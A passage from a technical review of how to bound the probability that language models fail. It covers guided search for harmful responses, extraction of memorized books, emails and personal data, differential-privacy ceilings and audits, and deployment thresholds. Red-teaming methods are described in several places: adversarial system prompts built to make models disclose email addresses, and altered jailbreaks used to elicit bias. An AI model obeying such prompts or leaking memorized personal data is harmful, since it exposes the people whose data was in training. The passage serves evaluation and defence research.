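The most probable failures can also mislead developers about where most of p lies. Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum (2008), in *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe a system with two branches. The most probable individual runs all take the left branch, but the right branch has a total probability of 0.6, spread over many runs of at most 0.006 each. Repairing only the left branch would leave p at 0.6 or more. Andrés and colleagues therefore group runs that follow the same pattern and report each group's total probability. Similarly, a language model can word the same harmful answer in thousands of ways, so training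 it to avoid the few most probable wordings may leave most of p in place.

### A search guided by the model's activations

Nazeri and colleagues search for failing responses with the help of a signal from inside the model. As in activation steering, they subtract the tested model's average activations on two sets of text to get a harmful direction, here using 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt, written by an unrestricted language model. The search then builds a tree of partial responses:

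1. Give each partial response a score, which is its probability multiplied by a measure of how closely its activations align with the harmful direction. A small bonus for short responses keeps the search from abandoning a branch too early.
2. Take the partial response with the highest score and run the model on it to get the most probable next tokens, for example the top ten.
3. Apply the oracle to each extended response. If it is a failure, add its probability to the lower bound and do not extend it further. Otherwise, keep it in the tree.
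4. After spending half the budget this way, take the most promising partial responses and extend each with the most probable next token until it fails or reaches the length cap.

If the harmful direction is wrong, the search will waste its budget on harmless branches and return a low bound. The bound will still be sound, because the direction only affects where the search looks. The oracle determines which responses count as failures, and the probabilities come from the model. Unlike an importance-sampling estimate, the result is never above p, provided that the program counts each failing response only once. The program must therefore remove a response from the tree after counting it in step 4, but the published pseudocode does not show this removal.

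### What the proven bounds settle

Nazeri and colleagues ran seven experiments on three fairly small open models, Phi-4, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, at several temperatures and with responses of up to 128 tokens. In most of the experiments, the oracle was a short list of forbidden terms, so p is the probability that a response mentions one of them, whether or not it would help anyone do harm. The equal budget of 1,000 generated tokens may favour the search, because the pseudocode counts one token for each expansion, even though scoring the new partial responses requires further runs of the model.

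These are four of the results at temperature 1 with top-k set to 10. The confidence intervals are the exact intervals described in the section on test runs.

| Model and prompt | Share of sampled responses that failed | 95% confidence interval for p | Proven lower bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0 | 0 to 0.264 | 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0 to 0.052 | 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first prompt | 0.086 | 0.024 to 0.207 | 4.18 × 10⁻⁹ |
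| Llama 3.1 8B, second prompt | 0.047 | 0.0058 to 0.161 | 5.18 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

For Phi-4, the combined interval runs from about 10⁻¹⁴ to 0.264. If users sent this prompt a million times a day, the lower end would mean one failure in about 120,000 years and the upper end 264,000 failures a day. The interval is sound, at 95 percent confidence for its upper end, but it is too wide to show whether the prompt meets any threshold a developer is likely to choose. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the failures they found that the model cannot be certified as safe. That conclusion holds only if the threshold is below the proven lower bound. At a threshold of one in a million, further testing could still certify the prompt as safe.

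The upper end is easy to improve because it reflects only about 12 complete responses. About 3,700 responses without a failure, or roughly 300,000 tokens, would bring it down to 0.001. The lower end rises as the search continues, but nobody can predict by how much.

The bound for Llama 3.2 3B is more useful. At a million requests a day, it guarantees an average of at least about three failures a week. It therefore certifies the prompt as risky at a threshold of 10⁻⁷, but doesn't show whether the prompt is risky at 10⁻⁶.

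The last two rows show how loose a proven bound can be. On the second prompt, Llama 3.1 8B failed in almost 5 percent of sampled responses, but the search proved only that p is at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. The lower end of the confidence interval is about ten trillion times higher than that bound. When failures are common enough to turn up in a sample, counting them gives a much better lower bound, though only at 95 percent confidence. The search is worth running mainly when sampling finds no failures.

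Point estimates can also come much closer to p than these proven bounds do. Yang and colleagues train an altered copy of a model to produce a chosen rare event, then use the copy for importance sampling. For events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, 95 percent of their estimates were, on average, within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the reference value. No individual estimate is guaranteed to be that accurate. But the evaluator can get a sound lower bound from the same run by adding up the exact probabilities, under the original model, of the distinct failures the copy generates.

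A lower bound reflects how much failing probability the search happened to find, so a smaller bound does not show a smaller risk. For Llama 3.2 3B, the proven bound is 5.95 × 10⁻⁷ at temperature 0.8 and 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ at temperature 1. With top-k set to 20, the order reverses, and the bounds are 2.78 × 10⁻⁷ at temperature 0.8 and 4.08 × 10⁻⁷ at temperature 1. Either temperature could have the higher true p, since each bound is compatible with any larger value.

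The failures that the search finds can be more informative than the bound. In one experiment, the search found a rare token that was consistently among the ten most probable next tokens, and after which the model gave harmful answers. A developer can train the model against all the harmful continuations of that token at once.

### Whether the top-k cut changes p

Top-k sampling rescales the probabilities of the tokens it keeps, so a bound computed with a top-k cut may not hold for the model without one. Nazeri and colleagues define p for the model's own distribution, but their pseudocode takes the next-token probabilities for a given temperature and top-k setting, which leaves unclear whether the search rescales them after the cut. If it keeps ten tokens with their original probabilities, the cut only limits which outputs the search covers, and the bound holds for the model without a cut.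 If it rescales the probabilities, the bound holds for a model that samples with the cut and may be too high for one that samples without it.

Rescaling can cause a large error. If the ten kept tokens have 95 percent of the probability at each of 20 steps, rescaling multiplies the probability of the response by 1/0.95²⁰, or about 2.8. An evaluator who records the kept share at every step can reverse this exactly. Otherwise, it is safer to read each bound as applying to sampling at the stated top-k and temperature. This reading is sound whether or not the probabilities were rescaled, because rescaling can only raise the probability of a response whose tokens were all kept.

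On that reading, changing top-k changes p as well as the search. On another prompt to Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, raising top-k from 10 to 20 increased the proven bound from 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, a factor of 17 billion. The more probable failures may begin with tokens that the narrower setting excludes, in which case p is lower at top-k 10. The search may also have taken a better branch at top-k 20. The bounds alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

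### A head-to-head test with BEAVER

Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own implementation of this guided search and compared it with their program, BEAVER, on the first 50 prompts of their secure-code and toxicity sets. On each prompt, the guided search was allowed as many forward passes as BEAVER had used. They also ran a sampling method that adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct responses it draws, with a limit of 2,500 forward passes. The failure threshold was t = 0.1.

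| Task | Model | Guided search: certified risky | Sampling with exact probabilities: certified risky | BEAVER: certified risky | BEAVER: certified safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Qwen3-4B | 12 | 17 | 19 | 10 |
| Secure code | Gemma-3-12B | 13 | 17 | 18 | 11 |
| Toxicity | Qwen3-4B | 6 | 2 | 8 | 22 |
| Toxicity | Gemma-3-12B | 20 | 8 | 47 | 0 |

BEAVER certified more prompts as risky than the guided search did in all four tests. The difference was largest for toxicity on Gemma-3-12B, where BEAVER's average lower bound on p was 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the guided search. The guided search used 1.1 to 1.8 times as many forward passes as BEAVER, because it runs the model on the new partial responses to score them.

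Wadhwa and colleagues, who developed BEAVER, ran this comparison, and Nazeri and colleagues might have chosen better settings for the guided search. The comparison also tests the guided search on a task for which it has little advantage. To certify a prompt as risky at t = 0.1, a program has to find failing responses with a large total probability, and starting with the most probable responses is a good way to do that. The guided search can follow a single suspicious branch down to a probability of 10⁻¹⁴, whereas BEAVER, with the tolerance of 0.001 used here, stops extending a response once its probability falls to 0.001. A comparison at a threshold such as 10⁻⁶ would be more relevant to rare failures, but Wadhwa and colleagues do not report one.

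### Why a lower bound cannot certify safety

The guided search could not certify any prompt as safe, however long it ran. Certifying safety requires an upper bound of at most t, but a method that only adds up the failures it finds always has an upper bound of 1. In the Phi-4 experiment at temperature 0.2, the search found no failures, so its lower bound was 0. This could mean that the model never fails or that the search missed its failures.

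The method could also record the safe responses it completes and subtract their probability from 1 to get an upper bound, as BEAVER does. But a search for harmful branches completes few safe responses, so this bound would stay close to 1. An evaluator who wants both kinds of verdict would do better to get the upper bound from a test run.

The same limit applies to whole populations of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random from a collection of adversarial toxicity prompts and counted those that BEAVER certified risky at t = 0.1. With 95 percent confidence, at least 90 percent of the collection is risky for Gemma-3-12B and at least 13.8 percent is risky for Qwen3-4B. The upper end of the Qwen3-4B interval, 22.8 percent, limits only the share of prompts that BEAVER would certify risky. BEAVER left another 104 of the 300 prompts open for this model, and any of them could be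 risky too.

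## Bounds on privacy leakage

In a privacy test, the evaluator often knows the failing response in advance, such as a particular phone number, an email address or a passage from the training data. The evaluator can then compute its exact probability without searching or sampling, by adding the secret after the prompt and running the model once over the whole text. This forward pass gives the probability of each token in the secret given the text before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the secret.

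Suppose a prompt ends with "Maria's door code is", and the correct six-digit code consists of two tokens. If the model assigns the first token a probability of 0.02 and the second 0.5 after that, it generates the code with probability 0.01. The same calculation works for a secret with probability 10⁻²⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling outputs.

### Why an exact probability is still a lower bound

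The product is the exact probability of one wording after one prompt. It leaves out other responses that leak just as much, such as one that gives Maria's code with a space in the middle. The product is therefore only a lower bound on the failure probability p.

Near copies can make up most of the probability that a model reproduces a passage. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) prompted models with passages from *The Great Gatsby*. After one passage, Llama 1 13B generates exactly the next 50 tokens of the novel with probability 0.143. The probability is at least 0.716 if continuations with up to five tokens inserted, deleted or replaced also count.

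The bound comes from a search that keeps only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the exact probabilities of the near copies among 800 finished continuations. This takes about as much computation as sampling 20 continuations. The paper estimates that sampling would need about 100,000 continuations to measure a probability near 0.001 reliably.

For the larger Llama 2 70B, 1,606 overlapping passages of the novel reach a probability of 0.001 only when near copies are counted. The exact text of 1,289 of these passages has probability zero, because the model sampled from its 40 most probable tokens at each step and at least one original token was not among them. The differences between the near copies and the original are often trivial, such as a space after a dash. The method can also produce an upper bound by adding the probability of discarded branches that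 could still have become near copies, but Cooper and colleagues find that this bound is often loose.

Other prompts can extract the same secret. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested a small Llama model in seven languages and found systematic differences in how often it revealed personal data. A low probability of leakage after an English prompt is therefore weak evidence of a low probability in another language.

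### Repeated attempts

An attacker can try more than once. If a secret has probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To reach a chance of c, the attacker needs

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed this measure to replace a yes-or-no test. The older test gives the model the beginning of a training document, always takes the most probable next token, and checks whether the result matches the original. In one example, the output of the open model Pythia 12B matches the original for 36 tokens, but the correct next token is only the second most probable, so the output diverges and the test records no leak. With random sampling, the model generates the whole 50-token passage with probability 0.162, so 14 attempts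 give an attacker a better than 90 percent chance of seeing it. If the probability were 0.001, the same chance would take about 2,300 attempts. The attacker may also be able to recognize the correct output, for instance by calling a generated phone number.

On 10,000 emails from Enron, an energy company whose staff emails became public, the older test extracted 1.3 percent of passages from Pythia 2.8B. With repeated sampling, the share rose to a maximum of 9.04 percent. The older test can also overstate the risk when an attacker has few attempts. If a passage counts only when it has at least an even chance of appearing, an attacker needs more than 17 attempts to match the 1.3 percent by sampling. The ranking of models can also depend on the method, since Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B in the older test but less under repeated sampling.

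### Books and personal data

Averages over a training set can hide large differences between documents. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorization of 200 books across 14 models. At every tenth character of a book, they prompted the model with 50 tokens and computed the exact probability that it would generate the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.001, which requires a geometric mean probability of about 0.87 per correct token.

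Most of the models did not memorize most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B memorized a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the model generated a nearly perfect copy of the book without random sampling.

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested Pythia models on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses from their training data. Given the text that came before each item, Pythia-6.9B reproduced 13.6 percent of them exactly, and the much smaller Pythia-160M reproduced 2.7 percent. These figures come from always taking the most probable token, so repeated sampling may extract a considerably larger share.

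### Memorized or merely predictable

A model can reproduce text it was never trained on. It will usually repeat a sentence when asked, and it can complete a common phrase because the phrase is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each training passage with passages of the same kind that the model cannot have been trained on, such as Wikipedia articles written after its training data ends.

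Their test classifies the candidate passage as memorized if its probability is higher than those of all 999 unseen passages. An unseen passage drawn in the same way as those 999 would pass by luck at most 1 time in 1,000. This guarantee depends on how well the comparison passages match the candidate. Hayes and colleagues had earlier compared the Enron emails with unseen spam, which differs enough from office email to make the comparison less convincing.

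Short texts give the most misleading evidence of leakage. The open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54 percent of ten-token Wikipedia passages from its training data, and 1.84 percent of those it had not seen. Predictability could therefore explain about a quarter of the apparent leaks.

By contrast, Llama 3.1 70B assigns such tiny probabilities to unseen 50-token passages from books that a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the book, can indicate memorization. At a million attempts a day, a passage with probability 10⁻²⁰ would appear about once in 270 billion years. The text is in the model in some form, but nobody will extract it with that prompt. A different prompt might still work.

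### Email addresses in BEAVER's test

BEAVER, a deterministic search program, can bound the probability that a model leaks any secret on a list. Wadhwa and colleagues tested it on 300 prompts for each of five models. Each prompt shows five names with their email addresses, all from one domain, then gives a sixth name and asks for that person's address. The prompt also tells the model to answer without refusing. A response is a failure if it contains any of 3,294 Enron addresses, and the failure threshold is t = 0.1.

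| Model | Certified risky | Certified safe | Open | Average bounds on p | Forward passes: BEAVER | Forward passes: sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 | 147 | 0 | 0.483 to 0.487 | 16 | 251 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 | 151 | 4 | 0.464 to 0.473 | 17 | 264 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 | 86 | 52 | 0.487 to 0.530 | 26 | 236 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 | 124 | 19 | 0.514 to 0.534 | 20 | 243 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 | 133 | 16 | 0.477 to 0.490 | 15 | 255 |

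Because the answers are short, these bounds are much tighter than those for insecure code or toxicity. The prompts also divide sharply into safe and risky ones. For Qwen3-4B, the 147 safe prompts each have a p of at most 0.1, so the 153 risky ones must average at least 0.85 for the overall average to be 0.483.

The sampling method adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct responses it draws. Its count of risky prompts never differed from BEAVER's by more than one, but it needed about 13 times as many forward passes as BEAVER because it kept drawing the same few probable addresses, and repeated responses don't tighten the bounds.

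This oracle counts any match on the list as a disclosure, but a match does not show that the model memorized the address. If the examples pair "Jane Doe" with janedoe at some domain, a model can guess the address of "John Roe" from the pattern. It could also copy one of the five example addresses, which tells the user nothing new but would count as a failure if that address is on the list. To measure how much of the result comes from guessing, one could run the same prompts for invented people and count how often the model produces their invented addresses.

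### The ceiling from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits leakage through the way developers train a model. Take two training sets that are identical except that one includes a particular person's data. Training is partly random, so each set can lead to many different models. The training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set A of possible models,

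P(the model is in A, with the data) ≤ e^ε × P(the model is in A, without the data) + δ,

and the same holds with the two training sets swapped. When ε and δ are both near zero, including the person's data makes almost no difference to the model that comes out.

This definition also limits the probability of any response. For a given prompt and secret, let f be the probability that a trained model generates the secret. The average of f over training runs is the integral of P(f > u) for u from 0 to 1. The definition applies to the set of models with f > u for each u, so

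average f with the data ≤ ∫ [e^ε × P(f > u, without the data) + δ] du = e^ε × (average f without the data) + δ.

The probability of leaking a secret is therefore at most e^ε times what it would be without the person's data, plus δ. If Maria's door code is a random six-digit number that appears only in her own data, a model trained without her data generates it with probability 10⁻⁶ on average. If δ is negligible, the upper bounds on the probability of leaking her code are as follows.

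| ε | Factor e^ε | Ceiling on the probability of the code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.003 |
| 14 | 1.2 million | above 1, so vacuous |

The ceiling also covers repeated attempts, but it rises with their number because even a model trained without Maria's data becomes more likely to produce her code. In 1,000 attempts, that model has about a 0.001 chance of producing it, so the ceiling at ε = 2 is about 0.0074. The protection is weak by design for guessable facts. If a model trained without a person's data can guess their address half the time, applying the definition to the chance of not producing the address gives a ceiling of 0.93 on the chance of producing it at ε = 2.

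Unlike BEAVER's bounds, these ceilings apply to the average over the randomness of training, so a single run could produce a model that leaks more. At ε = 2, at most about one run in 1,350 can give Maria's code a probability of 0.01 or more, since a larger share would push the average above the ceiling of 7.4 × 10⁻⁶.

### A model with a stated guarantee

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google language model with a billion parameters, trained from the start with differential privacy. Each training step limits how much any one example can change the model and then adds random noise. The developers calculate the combined effect of 100,000 steps and guarantee an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Developers also commonly add private training as a last stage, after training a model without protection, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the data used in the first stage.

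VaultGemma's guarantee is for a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not for a person. If a sequence occurs twice in the training data, the guarantee applies to each copy separately. Comparing training with both copies to training with neither means applying the inequality twice, which doubles ε. A document could be sampled up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three. At seven copies the general formula gives ε = 14, which makes the ceiling for Maria's code vacuous. A secret that appears on several web pages has the same problem, even if each page is sampled only once.

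Google's researchers also tested the model on roughly a million training passages, prompting it with 50 tokens from each and checking whether it reproduced the next 50. They found no exact copies and none within an edit distance of 10 percent, while all the earlier Gemma models showed some memorization. By the rule of three, at most about 3 in a million passages would fail this test, at 95 percent confidence. Training for privacy also weakens the model. It scores 11 percent on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40 percent for the similar-sized Gemma 3 model, and its developers rate it about as useful overall as models from about five years earlier.

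### Attacking a model to find a floor for ε

An audit works in the opposite direction, using a successful attack to prove that ε cannot be below some value. The auditor plants a test record, known as a canary, in some training sets and leaves it out of others. An attack then examines each trained model and guesses whether the canary was there. Let TPR be the share of models with the canary for which the attack guesses "present", and FPR the share of models without it for which it makes the same guess. Differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, so

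ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

The auditor can only estimate both rates from a limited number of trials. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), an audit of a method for making synthetic data, therefore uses a lower confidence bound for TPR and an upper one for FPR. It also applies the formula to guesses of "absent" and takes the higher of the two results.

Suppose the attack classifies the canary as present in 400 of 1,000 models trained with it and 20 of 1,000 trained without it. The observed rates give a point estimate of ln(0.40/0.02) = 3.0. With 95 percent confidence, TPR is at least 0.37 and FPR is at most 0.031, so the sound lower bound is ln(0.37/0.031) = 2.5.

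The number of trials also limits how high a floor can be. If an attack makes no errors on 1,000 models of each kind, its true FPR could still be as high as 0.0037, so the floor is only 5.6 even if training provided no privacy protection. Showing a floor of 8 this way would take about 11,000 models of each kind, which is infeasible for a large language model.

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) reduced the number of models an audit must train to one. The auditor flips a coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it, trains the model once and scores every canary. The auditor then guesses "present" for the highest scores and "absent" for the lowest, and can skip the rest. Before training, the odds that a canary is included are even. Under differential privacy with δ = 0, seeing the model can change those odds by a factor of at most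 e^ε, so each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). If 95 of 100 guesses are right, the lower bound on ε is about 2.2 at 95% confidence.

### What a wide gap means

In audits of image classifiers, the lower bound on ε can be far below the proven upper bound. For models with a proven ε of 4, *UniAud* (2025) reports lower bounds from earlier audits of about 1.3 when the auditor sees only the finished model and about 2.2 when the auditor has access to the training process. Its own method, which needs one training run, gives a lower bound between the two. A lower bound of 1.3 means that the canary makes some outcome at least 3.7 times as likely, while an upper bound of 4 means that, leaving δ aside, it makes no outcome more than 55 times as likely.

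Audits of language models give similarly modest lower bounds on leakage. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on Enron emails with differential privacy. Its lower bounds were mostly above 1 when it updated the whole model, but did not always exceed 1 when it updated only a small set of added weights.

One explanation for the gap is that the upper bound is pessimistic. Its proof has to hold for the worst possible record and for an attacker who sees every training step, while a real attacker usually sees only the final model. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) supports this explanation. It calculates a heuristic ε for an attacker limited to the final model and finds that this predicts audit results well, including for a Gemma 2 model fine-tuned on conversations. But the heuristic ε is not a proven bound, and the canaries in that test were tokens missing from the conversations,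 which the paper does not claim are the best possible canaries.

The other explanation is that the attack is weak, and good evidence suggests that this is often part of the reason. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) designed better canaries for image models and, with one audit procedure, got floors several times higher than before, though the gain was less consistent at a proven ε of 1. Since the models had not become less private, the earlier floors must have been too low.

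Even the formula can account for much of the gap. *SnapAudit* (2025) assumes that the mechanism leaks information in the same pattern as adding normally distributed noise, and computes

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and a larger μ means less privacy. With the confidence bounds from the 1,000-model example, μ is at least 1.54, which corresponds to an ε of about 7.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The general formula gave 2.5 for the same guesses. The higher floor is sound only if the assumption about the noise is right.

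Two checks can help separate the explanations. The auditor can run the same attack on a model trained without privacy protection, as *UniAud* does. If the floor is still only 3, the audit could not have produced a floor above about 3 for the protected model, so a gap above that level is not evidence that the ceiling is pessimistic. They can also audit a simple procedure whose exact ε is known. If the floor falls well short of that value too, some of the gap comes from the audit itself.

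An auditor can also give the attack all the access that the proof allows for. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues did this in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) and got lower bounds on leakage close to the proven upper bound on standard datasets. The upper bound is therefore not very pessimistic for an attacker who can watch and interfere with training. If the lower bound drops when the attacker sees only the final model, either hiding the training steps protects people or the attack makes poor use of what it can still see. A tighter proof for the final model could show that hiding the steps helps, and a stronger attack could show that the first attack was weak.

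The choice of canary determines whose risk the audit measures. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) notes that unusual canaries reveal more about the worst case, while canaries that resemble the real data may reveal more about ordinary users. An audit with ordinary-looking canaries can therefore give a small lower bound on leakage even when leakage is serious for someone whose data is unusual.

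If the floor is above the proven ceiling, the proof or the software has an error, unless the confidence bound is wrong, which has a small chance of happening. A floor far below the ceiling does not justify replacing the ceiling with the lower number. If a model has a proven ε of 8 and an audited floor of 2, the proven limit for Maria's code is still 0.003, not the 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ that an ε of 2 would give.

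## What a claim that a model is safe enough to deploy must show

Deciding whether to deploy a model requires comparing a bound on its failure probability p with a failure threshold t. One way to choose t is to start from the number of failures that would be acceptable over the whole deployment. In N independent uses, the expected number of failures is Np, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 10⁻⁶ and a million uses, that chance is about 63 percent.

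### From tolerated failures to a threshold

A decision-maker who accepts m failures on average needs t = m/N. One who accepts only a small chance c of any failure at all needs t to be about c/N. For a service with a million uses a day over a year, N is 365 million, which gives these thresholds:

| What the decision-maker accepts in a year | Threshold t | Clean trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
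| 1,000 failures on average | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 million |
| 1 failure on average | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 billion |
| A 5 percent chance of any failure | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 21 billion |

The required number of clean trials is about 3N/m by the rule of three, so certifying an average of at most one failure takes three test runs for every use in the deployment. A developer who cannot test that much can release the model in stages, provided that somebody would notice the failures. After a first stage of N₁ uses without a failure, p is at most 3/N₁ at 95 percent confidence, so a second stage ten times as large will have at most 30 failures on average.

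The value of m depends on how bad each failure is, so it can't be derived from statistics. A company might accept a thousand rude replies a year but not one working recipe for a nerve agent, so it needs a separate threshold for each kind of failure.

The threshold also depends on which uses count. Suppose one request in 10,000 asks for something harmful and the others never lead to this kind of failure. The service then has 36,500 relevant uses a year, and allowing an average of one failure a year gives t = 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ for harmful requests. About 110,000 clean trials on such requests would certify this, instead of 1.1 billion on ordinary traffic. But the calculation depends on the share of harmful requests, which can rise quickly once a way of attacking the model becomes public.

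Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER with a threshold of t = 0.1, which is far too high for a decision to deploy. A prompt with a failure probability p just below 0.1 counts as safe, yet ten attempts at it give a 65 percent chance of at least one failure, and a million uses a day would produce almost 100,000 failures a day. The threshold is still useful for finding bad prompts, because a prompt that is risky at 0.1 is also risky at every lower threshold.

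### A certificate for a population of prompts

Wadhwa and colleagues estimated the shares of risky toxicity prompts reported earlier by running BEAVER on 300 random prompts, counting those it certified risky and computing a Clopper–Pearson interval. They did the same for email addresses and secure code. In all three populations, each prompt combines a benchmark request with an adversarial system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message. A program builds the system prompt from a persona, such as an assistant that restores damaged database records, and inserts extra instructions at random, such as an order not to hide the email address.

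The populations contain 10,000 prompts for email addresses, 4,096 for secure code and 5,000 for toxicity. For each of the five models, at least 42 percent of the email prompts are risky, with 95 percent confidence. The five intervals overlap, so this test doesn't show which model leaks least. On secure code, at least 27 percent of prompts are risky for each model, and for Llama-3.3-70B the lower bound is about 46 percent. We can infer little about ordinary traffic from these figures, because the researchers built the populations to provoke failures. The email population, for instance, uses a single persona and 50 base requests.

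Since any open prompt could be risky too, an upper limit on the risky share has to include them all. The difference can be large:

| Model and task | Risky / safe / open | Lower limit on risky share | Upper limit, open prompts counted as safe | Upper limit, open prompts counted as risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, email | 153 / 147 / 0 | 45% | 57% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, email | 162 / 86 / 52 | 48% | 60% | 76% |
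| Qwen3-4B, secure code | 103 / 54 / 143 | 29% | 40% | 86% |

Only the last column supports a claim of safety. In the third row, the risky share could be anywhere from 29 to 86 percent, mostly because the search left almost half of the prompts unresolved.

Even if BEAVER certified all 300 prompts safe at t = 0.1, up to 1 percent of the population could still be risky at 95 percent confidence. Risky prompts might fail every time and safe ones up to a tenth of the time, so the average p could be as high as 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.11. Showing that the average p is at most 10⁻⁶ this way would take about six million prompts, each certified safe at about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Drawing one response to each of three million random prompts and finding no failures would establish the same bound with far less computation. The reason to verify prompts individually is to learn how many are dangerous, which one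 response per prompt can't establish.

### Sampling the prompt and the response together

Most certificates for populations of prompts use the method that takes less computation. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLMCert-B, which tests whether a model treats demographic groups differently. It takes prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as requests to continue a sentence about a male or a female programmer. It puts the same random text in front of each prompt, collects the responses and applies a bias detector to them. After 50 rounds, each with new random text, it computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a biased set of responses. It needs only the responses, so it also works on models that outsiders can't inspect.

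In one version of the test, the random text is an altered jailbreak, a passage written to make a model ignore its safety training. The program mixes in sentences from other jailbreaks and replaces a few tokens at random. These are some of the results for 250 sentences about professions, converted to failure rates:

| Model | No added text | Original jailbreak | Altered jailbreaks, average bounds |
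|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 59% | 58% to 78% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.8% | 26% | 17% to 40% |
| GPT-4 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 4% to 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0% to 8% |

GPT-4 resisted the original jailbreak but not the altered ones, so a test with one fixed wording would have missed the problem. The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less informative than it looks, because with 50 rounds the upper bound is 7 percent even if no response shows bias. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails 2 percent of the time. The bias detector also agreed with human judges in only 76 percent of cases. Chaudhary and colleagues say their results describe average behaviour, because an attacker could find worse text than the random text they tested.

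### What an average conceals

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 causes a failure half the time and the others never do. The average failure probability p is 0.00005, so a developer with a threshold of 0.0001 could correctly certify the model as safe. An adversary who knows the bad prompt needs two attempts on average to get a failure, and has a more than 99 percent chance of getting at least one in seven attempts.

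The developer could instead try to show that at most one in 10,000 prompts is risky, which takes about 30,000 random prompts, all certified safe. At the speed of BEAVER's experiments, 300 prompts in 25 minutes, this would take about 42 hours, and the result would still not rule out the one bad prompt.

The risk from an adversary depends on the highest p among the prompts the adversary can find. A random sample of prompts, however large, gives no useful upper bound on that maximum unless it includes every available prompt. Forecasts based on extreme value theory don't cover an adversary's search either. A developer can give skilled testers the same access and time as a likely attacker, but if they find no failures, that is evidence about their methods and doesn't bound p. A developer who bases a safety claim on an average should therefore state that it covers only users who aren't trying to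 cause a failure.

### Use that differs from the test

Ordinary use can also differ from the test. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing populations of prompts, including prompts with images. In one experiment, the researchers asked two models that can read images whether a right turn was possible in simulated road scenes where it always was. With 95 percent confidence, Qwen2-VL-7B's error rate was 12 to 22 percent in clear weather and 90 to 97 percent in heavy rain. At least some of these errors came from excessive caution, as when one answer advised against turning because of poor visibility.

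On another question, whether the car needed to stop, the change went the other way. The model Llava was wrong in 70 to 81 percent of clear scenes and 29 to 42 percent of rainy ones. We therefore can't reliably infer from a certificate for clear weather how often the model will fail in rain, or even whether it will do better or worse.

Sampling settings can matter just as much. Chaudhary and colleagues also ran BEAVER through Lumos on ten populations of adversarial prompts that ask for email addresses, using 50 prompts from each. They averaged BEAVER's lower and upper bounds separately and widened the interval to allow for the choice of prompts. The resulting bounds on the probability of failure averaged 0.24 to 0.48 for Qwen3-4B and 0.10 to 0.61 for Llama 3.2 3B. When they drew one response per prompt instead, the interval was 0.01 to 0.06 for both models.

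The average of p over all prompts equals the chance that a random response to a random prompt fails, so the two methods should agree if they measure the same thing. Chaudhary and colleagues explain that the single responses came from the models' default sampling settings, while BEAVER's bounds cover all possible responses. A developer could honestly quote the lower figures for the default settings, but both models are open, so anyone who downloads them can change those settings.

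A certificate gives weaker protection when users can make repeated attempts. If each response has a failure probability of at most t, the chance of at least one failure in n responses is at most nt. A service that lets users regenerate an answer 100 times therefore needs a threshold 100 times lower to give the same protection per question. This calculation only covers repeats of prompts that meet the threshold, and a user who rewords a request after every refusal may soon reach one whose failure probability is above t.

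### Answers that follow a chain of reasoning

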